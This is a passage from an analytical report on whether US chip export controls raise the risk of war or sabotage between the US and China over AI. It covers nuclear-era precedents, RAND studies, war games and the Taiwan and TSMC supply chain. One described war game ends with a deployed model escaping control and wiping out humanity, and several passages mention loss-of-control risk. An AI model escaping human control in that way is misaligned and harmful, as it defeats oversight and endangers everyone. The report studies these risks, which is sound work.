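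The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that the Soviet and Chinese economies had largely isolated themselves by choice during the Cold War, so they had less trade to lose than China has today. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) still finds the situations similar enough to draw lessons from CoCom. Four differences matter most to the question of war.

| | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc, 1950–1994 | China's AI chips since 2022 |
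|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Too little synthetic oil, but foreign oil fields within reach | Domestic, copied and smuggled technology | Weaker domestic chips, smuggled and rented chips |
| Stocks | 18–24 months, shrinking daily | No single stock that could run out | Chips that keep working but fall behind newer ones |
| Speed of harm | Months to two years | Decades | Years, or less if AI automates AI research |
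| Nuclear weapons | Neither side | Both sides | Both sides |

The clearest difference from the 1941 oil embargo on Japan is that chips are not used up as oil is, so a data center can still train models next year with the chips it has now. Had Japan waited, its ships would have run out of fuel. If China waits, it will have a smaller share of a growing total of computing power, which is less urgent unless a deadline is coming. Huawei's imported high-bandwidth memory will soon run out, as Japan's oil would have, but that limits how many chips Huawei can add and does not stop its existing ones from running.

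Japan could also obtain oil through conquest. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that an army that captured an oil field could pump the oil, whereas a captured chip factory would still depend on Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals.

China's position is much closer to the Soviet Union's than to Japan's in stocks and nuclear weapons, but not in how quickly the controls could do harm. Soviet leaders had no reason to think that a lag in computers would decide the Cold War by a particular year. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a lag in superintelligence would decide their rivalry with the United States by a particular year, they would face a deadline like the one Japan's oil supply created.

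### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a temporary advantage as the only country with nuclear weapons. It tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting them, partly by joining Britain in buying up the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb, but they needed only four, helped by spies and by lower-grade ore. In mid-1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place in August 1949.

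Some Americans wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves argued in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before it became a threat. President Truman never adopted the idea. The military reasons against it were strong, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper for Truman, rejected preventive war because an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender and most Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

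British leaders reasoned similarly in 1936, when Germany was rearming. Levy's *Preventive War* describes research by Scott Silverstone, who found that they rejected military action partly because they feared it would leave their security problem unsolved and create an unstable peace. Neither government thought it could end the danger for good. A government with superintelligence might think it could, so the monopoly years are only partly reassuring about an American dash.

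The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop the program or accept American action against it, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. On September 15 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, but left open the possibility of one if fighting with China broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16, although American intelligence had estimated in August that the first test would probably come after the end of the year.

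In 1969, after clashes on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, but because China already had a few nuclear weapons, the episode is one of the closest precedents for considering a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's strategic programme.

### Osirak and Iran

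On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq was probably years from a weapon, but Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over the city.

The attack may also have backfired. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that its destruction led Iraq to begin a larger, secret programme that relied on enriching uranium.

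Iran's case shows that a short breakout time may explain little by itself about when a country is attacked. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. Israel attacked more than two years later, on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran's breakout time was short throughout that period, but attacking became less risky because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense.

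Officials gave very different estimates that June:

- General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told Congress that Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about a week, and enough for up to ten weapons in three.
- Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a weapon within months or a year.
- CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target.

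The estimates measured different things and could all have been correct. American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. President Trump dismissed that judgment and said Iran had been very close to having one.

The Pentagon estimated the June 2025 strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later, on February 28, 2026. A week before that, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had said Iran was probably a week from having bomb-making material. Yet in March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the previous June. Trump's aims in 2026 also included destroying Iran's missiles and navy. In both years leaders used the shortest estimates to justify attacking,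 but it is much less clear that those estimates caused the attacks.

Iraq and Iran were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. If China struck an American AI project, the target would be stronger than the attacker and have nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese project would be closer to the Iraqi and Iranian cases, except that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

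### Statistics on attacks and latency

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, or when the target was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation held states back.

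The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree on many issues, so two of the three conditions apply whichever country attacks the other. The third makes an American attack on China more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. But we can infer little about either attack from the finding on retaliation, because none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

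Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), examines whether latency protects a state or endangers it. More than 30 countries have had plants that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and most never built a bomb. He finds that latency can deter rivals but can also provoke attacks and arms races, especially when a state appears to be seeking weapons rather than showing restraint. This suggests that a large American lead in compute would alarm Beijing less if Washington could show that it wasn't preparing a dash to superintelligence. That would be hard, because the chips that train a commercial model can also train a superintelligence.

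### How far a handful of cases can go

Japan's 1941 attack on the United States shows that an embargo can lead a state to attack a much stronger rival. CoCom shows that a long technology embargo can also end without war. Iran before June 2025 shows that a breakout time of days or weeks doesn't automatically bring an attack.

These cases aren't enough to estimate the probability of an attack. Leaders considered attacking but held back in 1945–1949, in 1963–1964 and in 1969. If each episode had carried a 30% chance of an attack, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that all three ended peacefully. The episodes also weren't independent, since American officials in 1964 remembered the earlier debate. And historians know more about the wars that happened than about the ones leaders quietly ruled out.

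None of these cases combines the three features that make the AI argument distinctive: a weaker state with nuclear weapons, a rival close to a lasting advantage, and an embargo that widens the gap. But the American estimates of 1949 and 1964 both overstated how long a rival would take to build a bomb, and a government that counted on a long Chinese breakout time could make the same mistake.

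## Analysts and war games on attacks against AI projects

Nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so analysts who ask whether a state would attack a rival's AI projects rely on theory and war games. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), by two RAND researchers, is the most direct study. Burdette and Demelash assumed that rapid progress toward AGI continues, identified the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, and applied them to three scenarios in which pressure to attack could turn into war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but higher when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

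### The state ahead as the attacker

A state that is behind could prevent its rival from gaining a monopoly on AGI only by striking before the rival had it. A state that already had AGI might also strike, to preserve its monopoly, if a follower was about to build its own. While China is short of chips, that state would probably be the United States, although discussions of chip controls usually treat China as the likely attacker.

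Several things could make the decision to attack easier for the country that is ahead. Before anyone has AGI, Beijing would have to act on a forecast that AGI will shift the balance of power, that the Americans are close to it and that a strike would stop them. Once the United States had an AGI, its leaders would know what it could do, and it might help them attack, for instance by finding weaknesses in Chinese networks. They would also be attacking the weaker side. But a government that is comfortably ahead can put the decision off and may never need to attack.

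Export controls achieve part of what such an attack would. They delay China's arrival at AGI without killing anyone, and Washington can adjust them license by license. If both countries pooled their chips, China would lag by about two years, and an American president who wanted to keep a monopoly would have that long before force became the only way to extend it. If only China pooled its chips, the president could have to decide whether to use force within about six months.

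Export controls can substitute for sabotage only while they work. If smugglers or Chinese engineers defeated them after Washington had come to depend on its monopoly, sabotage would be the obvious replacement. Tight controls could therefore make an American attack less likely at first but only postpone the decision.

### Why some analysts rate the danger higher

*Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette's work at the low extreme of views on how likely preventive conflict is, and places Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), at the high extreme. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A government willing to take that risk would presumably accept some risk of war too.

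Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025) that the case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. Its supporters think superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but if Chinese leaders agree, they have a strong reason to stop the United States by force before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. They say he seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war while the lead was growing, and that Washington could afterwards either intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

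Game theorists disagree about whether the United States and China would sabotage each other's AI projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the two countries play the race only once, so that neither can punish sabotage or reward restraint in a later round. Adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

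### Nuclear retaliation

The strongest reason to doubt that either country would bomb the other's data centers is that both have nuclear weapons. James Fearon, whose theory of war explains the commitment problem, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI won't end mutual vulnerability. In his view, it would neither enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defense. The attacker could never test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

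A disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 600 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average six would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 400. A superintelligence would be more dangerous if it found a single method that worked against every warhead at once, though if that method failed, it would fail against all of them. IAPS considers the speculative possibility that miniature AI-powered attack drones could physically disable an arsenal, but doubts that an attacker could finish before the rival noticed and intervened.

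Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a country that could still destroy its cities. If he is right, China would survive losing the race as long as it could still destroy American cities, so it has less to gain from attacking as well as more to lose. He expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or spread subversion.

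Beijing cares about more than survival, however. Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion better than they protect its trade or its claims to disputed territory. A United States with far better AI might press China on both without threatening its existence.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that anyone can rule out what a superintelligence might do. They object that Fearon seems to discount the threat because it is hard to conceive of, which does not make it improbable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe, so fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage adds in his chapter that a state that thought a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

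A frightened government has options besides attacking. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state losing ground might automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That would make a disarming strike less tempting to the enemy but would also raise the chance of a launch by mistake.

### What leaders would believe and could see

Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't start a war over it. In 2025 Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, said he thought most of the administration's officials considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, overblown and unlikely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, which reports his view, also quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as taking the possibility of badly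 misaligned AI very seriously. Because views can differ this much between two successive administrations, disbelief is a weak guarantee of peace. Skeptics might also change their minds quickly if an AI were visibly automating research.

A government that did believe in the danger would struggle to know when to act. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may read the balance of power differently and each expect to win a war. Suppose Beijing's analysts detected nine out of ten American dashes but also raised a false alarm in one out of ten years without a dash. If the chance of a dash in any year were 5%, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false, and a leader who struck at every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary commercial project.

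IAPS thinks a sudden jump in capabilities, the case most likely to catch China unprepared, would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. With steady progress, Beijing would have time but no obvious moment to act.

In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about what this uncertainty implies for the pace of development. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period and give rivals a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage answers that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal would also work only if the competitors were open, but China has little reason to reveal how it is coping with chip shortages, and a country planning a dash would have little reason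 to reveal its progress.

### Sabotage that only delays

MAIM assumes that states can stop a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would achieve this, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's April 2025 essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Even a successful attack would only delay a developer that kept its staff and methods.

A delay's usefulness depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose each successful attack delays the American project by four months. If its own project went on undisturbed, China would need six successes to cancel a 22-month lag and two to cancel a six-month lag. Sabotage is therefore a poor way to catch up when the chip gap is wide. If China only wanted to keep the Americans from finishing, the gap would matter much less, but China would need to succeed about once every four months for as long as the standoff lasted.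 Each attack would also show the Americans which defenses to repair.

The usual reply is that covert sabotage is far less risky for the attacker than war. The source of a missile strike is obvious, but Mueller notes that the source of a cyberattack, physical sabotage or an assassination may not be, which makes these attacks hard to deter by threatening to retaliate. An attacker that expected to escape blame might act on much weaker evidence than it would need to start a war, so we can infer little about the probability of sabotage from Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war.

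But secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent. If American engineers blamed a failed training run on a software fault, they would fix the fault and try again, and Washington would learn nothing about Beijing's red lines. To deter a dash, China would have to reveal its ability to sabotage, which would make it harder to escape blame. Because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, a government in a crisis might mistake an accident for an attack. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems.

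Theft may suit China, as the weaker side, better than sabotage, because a stolen model shortens its lag immediately and sabotage doesn't advance its own AI. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. If Beijing believed that, it would have less reason to attack. But China's shortage of chips to run stolen models limits how useful theft would be.

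### What the war games and scenarios found

Researchers have no real cases to study, so they have borrowed war games from nuclear strategy. War on the Rocks describes these games as a source of data about people. Players bring their professional beliefs and risk tolerance, and a game is arguably more realistic than a survey because their decisions have consequences within it. When researchers run a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how the players reach their decisions.

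*Intelligence Rising* is a game about a race to advanced AI, in which teams representing governments and technology companies choose where to spend limited resources. TIME watched a session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game's 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The teams kept racing and spent nothing on safety research in the turn when human-level AI came within reach. In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control and wiped out humanity.

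The session is directly relevant to chip controls, but it is weak evidence of what China would do. The higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgment, and TIME doesn't report that the Chinese team chose to invade or struck an American AI project. TIME also notes that the nonprofit behind the game expects powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years and built that expectation into the rules. The players' decisions are more informative than the ending, because the players knew that recklessness could be disastrous and still distrusted each other enough to put capabilities first.

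RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises study American decisions. Participants confront an acute national or economic security crisis that also signals larger changes to come, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting benefit to whoever got it first urged a more aggressive response. They all faced the same facts, so this belief affected what they recommended. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about that step of the argument that comes from people making decisions, but the participants were advising an imaginary American government, and Chinese officials might reason differently.

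Real officials have held similar exercises. Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he began a planning process for AGI in the White House Situation Room. Representatives of the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played those moves against each other. The results are classified.

Writers control a written scenario even more than a moderator controls a game. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. It gathers much of that compute at one heavily guarded site and steals a leading American model. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. Some Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

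In that story, the weaker country steals and the stronger one sabotages, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that the leading country may be the more likely attacker. But this is only agreement between two groups of analysts, because no war-game players made the choices in the story.

These exercises can't show how likely an attack is. Even 20 games without an attack would be compatible with a 14% chance of one in each game, and the real chance may differ because players lose nothing themselves if their country loses, and they know the organizers invited them to discuss a crisis. The exercises are more useful for finding assumptions that matter, such as whether players think second place is permanent.

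### Defending, threatening and rewarding

In his chapter of the 2025 collection, Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three groups. A state can make attacks unlikely to succeed by hardening or hiding its facilities and making them quicker to recover (denial). It can threaten retaliation (punishment). Or it can offer rewards and reassurance, such as transparency or agreements to share technology, so that its rival prefers the status quo.

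Denial conflicts with MAIM, which keeps the peace only while projects remain vulnerable. If American data centers became impossible to sabotage, Beijing would lose its main way to stop an American dash without going to war. Hiding facilities would also make matters worse, because a hidden data center looks like part of a dash even if its owner hid it only to prevent theft.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first or how fast AI progresses. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when a country that could survive an attack and still respond had less need to strike first. It would neither slow AI down nor try to win the race. It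 would be easier to combine with chip controls if China could also make its AI industry resilient, but the controls deny China the spare chips that would help it recover from an attack.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Formal arms control would also be difficult, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the 2025 collection, because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks.

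### How a leader could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the hardest problem, which is how the United States could persuade other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. The proposal is meant to protect Americans from a preventive war, so it doesn't depend on sympathy for Beijing.

One approach is for a president to publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage America's reputation. Such a pledge reassures other countries only if the damage would exceed what an aggressive government could gain by breaking it. A decisive advantage might be worth so much that an aggressive government would keep the pledge until it could gain that advantage, then break it and accept the damage. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other countries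 might have no later opportunity to do so.

American intentions can also change. Beijing may trust one president but not the next, or expect any president to become more aggressive once dominance is possible. Washington's reversals on chip sales in 2025 mostly favored China, but they give Beijing grounds for concern because they show how easily a president can abandon a policy.

The alternative is to make the threatening act difficult or impossible, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee. The nearer-term measures it considers include:

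- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave
- using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities
- changing the staff, procedures and war powers that determine how the government may use AI

Its more speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and systems that automatically degrade. All of these would work only if a foreign government believed that the United States couldn't secretly undo them. A specification is only text, and a developer can train another model with a different specification.

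Even an honest signal can be misread. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If players can misread each other that badly in a simulation, governments will need much more than a speech to explain a promise about machines that don't yet exist.

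### Whether reassurance can work with the controls in place

Restraint in this sense is compatible with export controls, because Washington would keep its lead and promise not to use it for one purpose. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities as a separate strategy, and finds that reassurance is hardest when everyone is certain that only the United States will obtain the new capabilities. Export controls make that outcome more likely, which makes the promise harder to believe.

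The size of this effect depends on what Beijing doubts: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The table multiplies invented probabilities to give the danger as Beijing sees it.

| Situation | Advantage is possible | US obtains it | US uses it to destroy the Chinese state | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
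| Current controls, no assurances | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Current controls, some assurances | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Tighter controls, same assurances | 40% | 90% | 25% | 9% |
| US advantage certain, same assurances | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose Beijing would attack if it thought the danger exceeded 8%. Under the current controls, modest assurances would be enough, because Washington would only have to bring Beijing's estimate of the chance of American aggression below 40%. Under the tighter controls, they would not be enough, because the estimate would have to fall below about 22%. If Beijing were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the estimate would have to fall below 8%. Reassurance is still possible in this example, but each tightening of the controls requires a more convincing promise.

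The controls might also change the third probability. Beijing could read them as proof that Washington means to use its lead, which would undo some of what the assurances had achieved. They also make one of Mueller's rewards hard to offer, since a government can't easily share technology it is withholding. Washington could still offer other things, such as joint research on AI safety, which need not involve sharing chips. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed where more ambitious agreements fail.

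Time may also help, because a guarantee needn't last forever if the weaker state expects to catch up, as *Demonstrating Restraint* points out. On the most optimistic forecast for its chip industry, China might match American production in the mid-2030s, so an American guarantee made now would have to hold for roughly a decade. Stricter limits on the machines China needs for its chip factories would lengthen that period, and more presidents would have to keep the promise.

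## Whether the chip gap makes a move on Taiwan more likely

China could slow American AI without attacking anything in the United States, because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most powerful AI chips. Beijing claimed the island decades before those chips existed, so the chip gap could only add to an existing motive.

### The silicon shield

Many analysts have long thought that TSMC's factories help protect Taiwan, an idea known as the silicon shield. China buys Taiwanese chips, so a war that stopped the factories would hurt China's economy. The United States depends on the factories too, which gives it a reason to defend the island.

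Export controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip production stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose 100 and China 60, and that advanced AI chips account for 20 of China's 60. Once Washington has barred China from buying those chips, China would lose only 40, while the American loss would stay the same. China would still have some reason to avoid a halt, because it buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan. Washington can also restore part of the deterrent by licensing chip sales. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, so if China came to rely on licensed H200s, it would again lose AI chips when the factories stopped.

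*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that a shrinking window of opportunity gives Beijing another reason to act soon. Cutting off Taiwanese chips would slow American AI, but a cutoff will do less damage each year as TSMC builds factories in the United States.

They also point to the political calendar. President Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027. A Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

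Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that political considerations "will remain the primary factor" in Beijing's decisions on Taiwan, since the party has staked its legitimacy on unification. They also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the military after corruption scandals. Beijing may think the excitement about AGI is overblown, and much of its effort goes into applying AI in areas such as robotics. They therefore argue that chips would become a strong motive only if Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind.

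What China would gain depends on its goal. It could try to capture the factories, deprive the United States of their output, or win concessions by threatening to do so.

### Capturing the factories

TSMC's factories would be very valuable to China because they are far more advanced than SMIC's, but they probably wouldn't work for long under Chinese control. TSMC names Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron as long-time suppliers of its machines. All six are American, Dutch or Japanese, and their governments would presumably forbid them to help an occupier. Specialized chemicals would run out, and machines would drift out of adjustment or break, with no spare parts, software support or technicians from the suppliers to fix them. Many of the engineers who know how to tune the production line might flee or refuse to work.

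Small errors would be enough to ruin production, because making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of chips survive, but at 99.9% only 37% do.

TSMC's experience in Arizona shows how hard it is to get a production line running, even with every supplier's help. TSMC finished the building for its second factory there in 2025 and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It first has to install the machines and get them to produce usable chips consistently. Captured factories would already have their machines, but restarting a line that had stopped during a war would require some of the same work.

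China might get more from taking the machines apart. *America's chip export controls are working*, a January 2026 Noahpinion essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes a news report that Chinese engineers finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, partly because China can't match the precision of Western optics. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Captured machines would give these engineers optics to study and parts to reuse. That could help China's chip industry in the 2030s, but would probably come too late for a race that ended by 2030.

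Captured TSMC factories also wouldn't solve Huawei's most immediate problem, which is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

### Cutting off the supply

China could cut the United States off from Taiwan's chips by bombing the factories or blockading the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a long blockade could shut the factories down without damaging them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of compute and adds 100 a year, while China has 10 and adds 8. After two years the totals are 300 and 26, a ratio of 11.5 to 1. If a war cuts American additions by 90%, to 10 units a year, the United States has 120 units after two years and the ratio is 4.6 to 1. The United States is still far ahead because it keeps the chips it has already installed. China would never catch up at these rates because it adds only 8 units a year. Even if the United States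 added nothing, China would need more than 11 years to catch up.

This example assumes that the war leaves China's own chip supply unharmed, which is unlikely. China would lose any Nvidia chips it imports or smuggles, since TSMC makes those too. Its factories still use some foreign parts and chemicals, which the United States and its allies would probably stop selling. Fighting could also damage factories and power plants on the mainland. The table shows the American advantage after two years of war under different assumptions.

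| American additions during the war | China still adds 8 a year | China's additions fall by half | China's additions fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 4.6 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 10.3 to 1 |
| 30% of normal | 6.2 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 | 13.8 to 1 |
| 50% of normal | 7.7 to 1 | 11.1 to 1 | 17.2 to 1 |

If both countries lose 90% of their additions, the ratio is 10.3 to 1, only slightly better for China than the peacetime ratio of 11.5 to 1. If the United States keeps 30% of its supply and China keeps 10%, war leaves China further behind than peace would have. Beijing could therefore expect to gain from a cutoff only if it were confident in its own factories.

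China's production might also grow during the war. If it doubled every year from the initial 8 units while the United States added 10 a year, China would overtake the United States in the fifth year. But China would have to sustain that growth while at war and under a much tighter embargo.

The ratio matters less if Beijing only wants to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. If superintelligence takes 300 units, the United States would normally reach it in 2 years, but would need 20 if it could add only 10 units a year. China would need 36 years, so it would still lose the race, but it would have 18 more years to improve its position. If superintelligence takes only 110 units, the cutoff would lengthen the US timeline from about five weeks to one year. Better algorithms would shorten all of these times.

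Cutting off Taiwan's chip exports would work best early, while the United States still needs many more chips. Chinese leaders would therefore have to start a war when they knew least about how close superintelligence was. If they waited until American models were visibly speeding up AI research, most of the chips that mattered might already be in American data centers, though sabotage could still work then.

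### Threatening the supply

China could also use Taiwan's chips as leverage without destroying anything. It might announce coast guard inspections of ships bound for Taiwan, delay some cargoes, and offer to stop if Washington relaxed its export controls or Taipei agreed to political talks. In the example, the United States normally adds 25 units every three months. After a three-month disruption, those chips would arrive late if the factories had kept running, but would be lost if the factories had run out of fuel or materials.

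Coercion is much less risky than invasion because China can stop at any point. It also fits Beijing's long-standing preference for unification through pressure. Because of the chip gap, Beijing could demand access to chips in exchange for ending the disruption.

But such a deal would be hard to enforce. Washington could restore the controls once the ships were moving, and Beijing could resume the inspections. A disruption would also push American companies to move production out of Taiwan faster, so Beijing might be able to use the threat effectively only once. And if the United States sent warships to escort cargoes, a limited dispute could become a war that neither government wanted. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait leads to war. That could happen even if the crisis began over something else, because both governments would have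 more to lose by backing down.

### How soon Arizona could replace Taiwan

TSMC's first factory in Arizona, whose customers include Nvidia, has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 it brought in just over NT$40 billion, about 3% of TSMC's revenue, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*. But TSMC still does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so some AI chips made in Arizona have to be sent there to be finished, and a blockade would stop those too.

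On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC moved the start of volume production at its second Arizona factory, which will make 3-nanometer chips, up to the third quarter of 2027 (张, *台积电法说会*). GeekRadar reports a target of the end of the decade for the third factory and no production date for the fifth, where construction began on December 4, 2026. TSMC also began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) cites reports that two packaging plants will open by 2028 and that the third to sixth chip factories are due by 2030.

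The full plan costs $265 billion and covers 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Once the announced factories are complete, Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

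Most of the rest will presumably be in Taiwan, where TSMC is also expanding. The company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants on the island over the next few years and five or six abroad, 张 reports. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields around the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases. The United States may therefore depend on Taiwan for a smaller share of its chips but a larger number.

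Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in August 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. The schedule has since improved a little, but not enough to change that judgment much. Until the packaging plants open, the United States could lose more than the 90% of its supply assumed in the example if it were cut off. In a cutoff around 2030, it might keep 30%, or more if Arizona made AI chips before anything else. The first factory there will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. Washington could order it to put AI chips first, although each new design would take time to test on the line.

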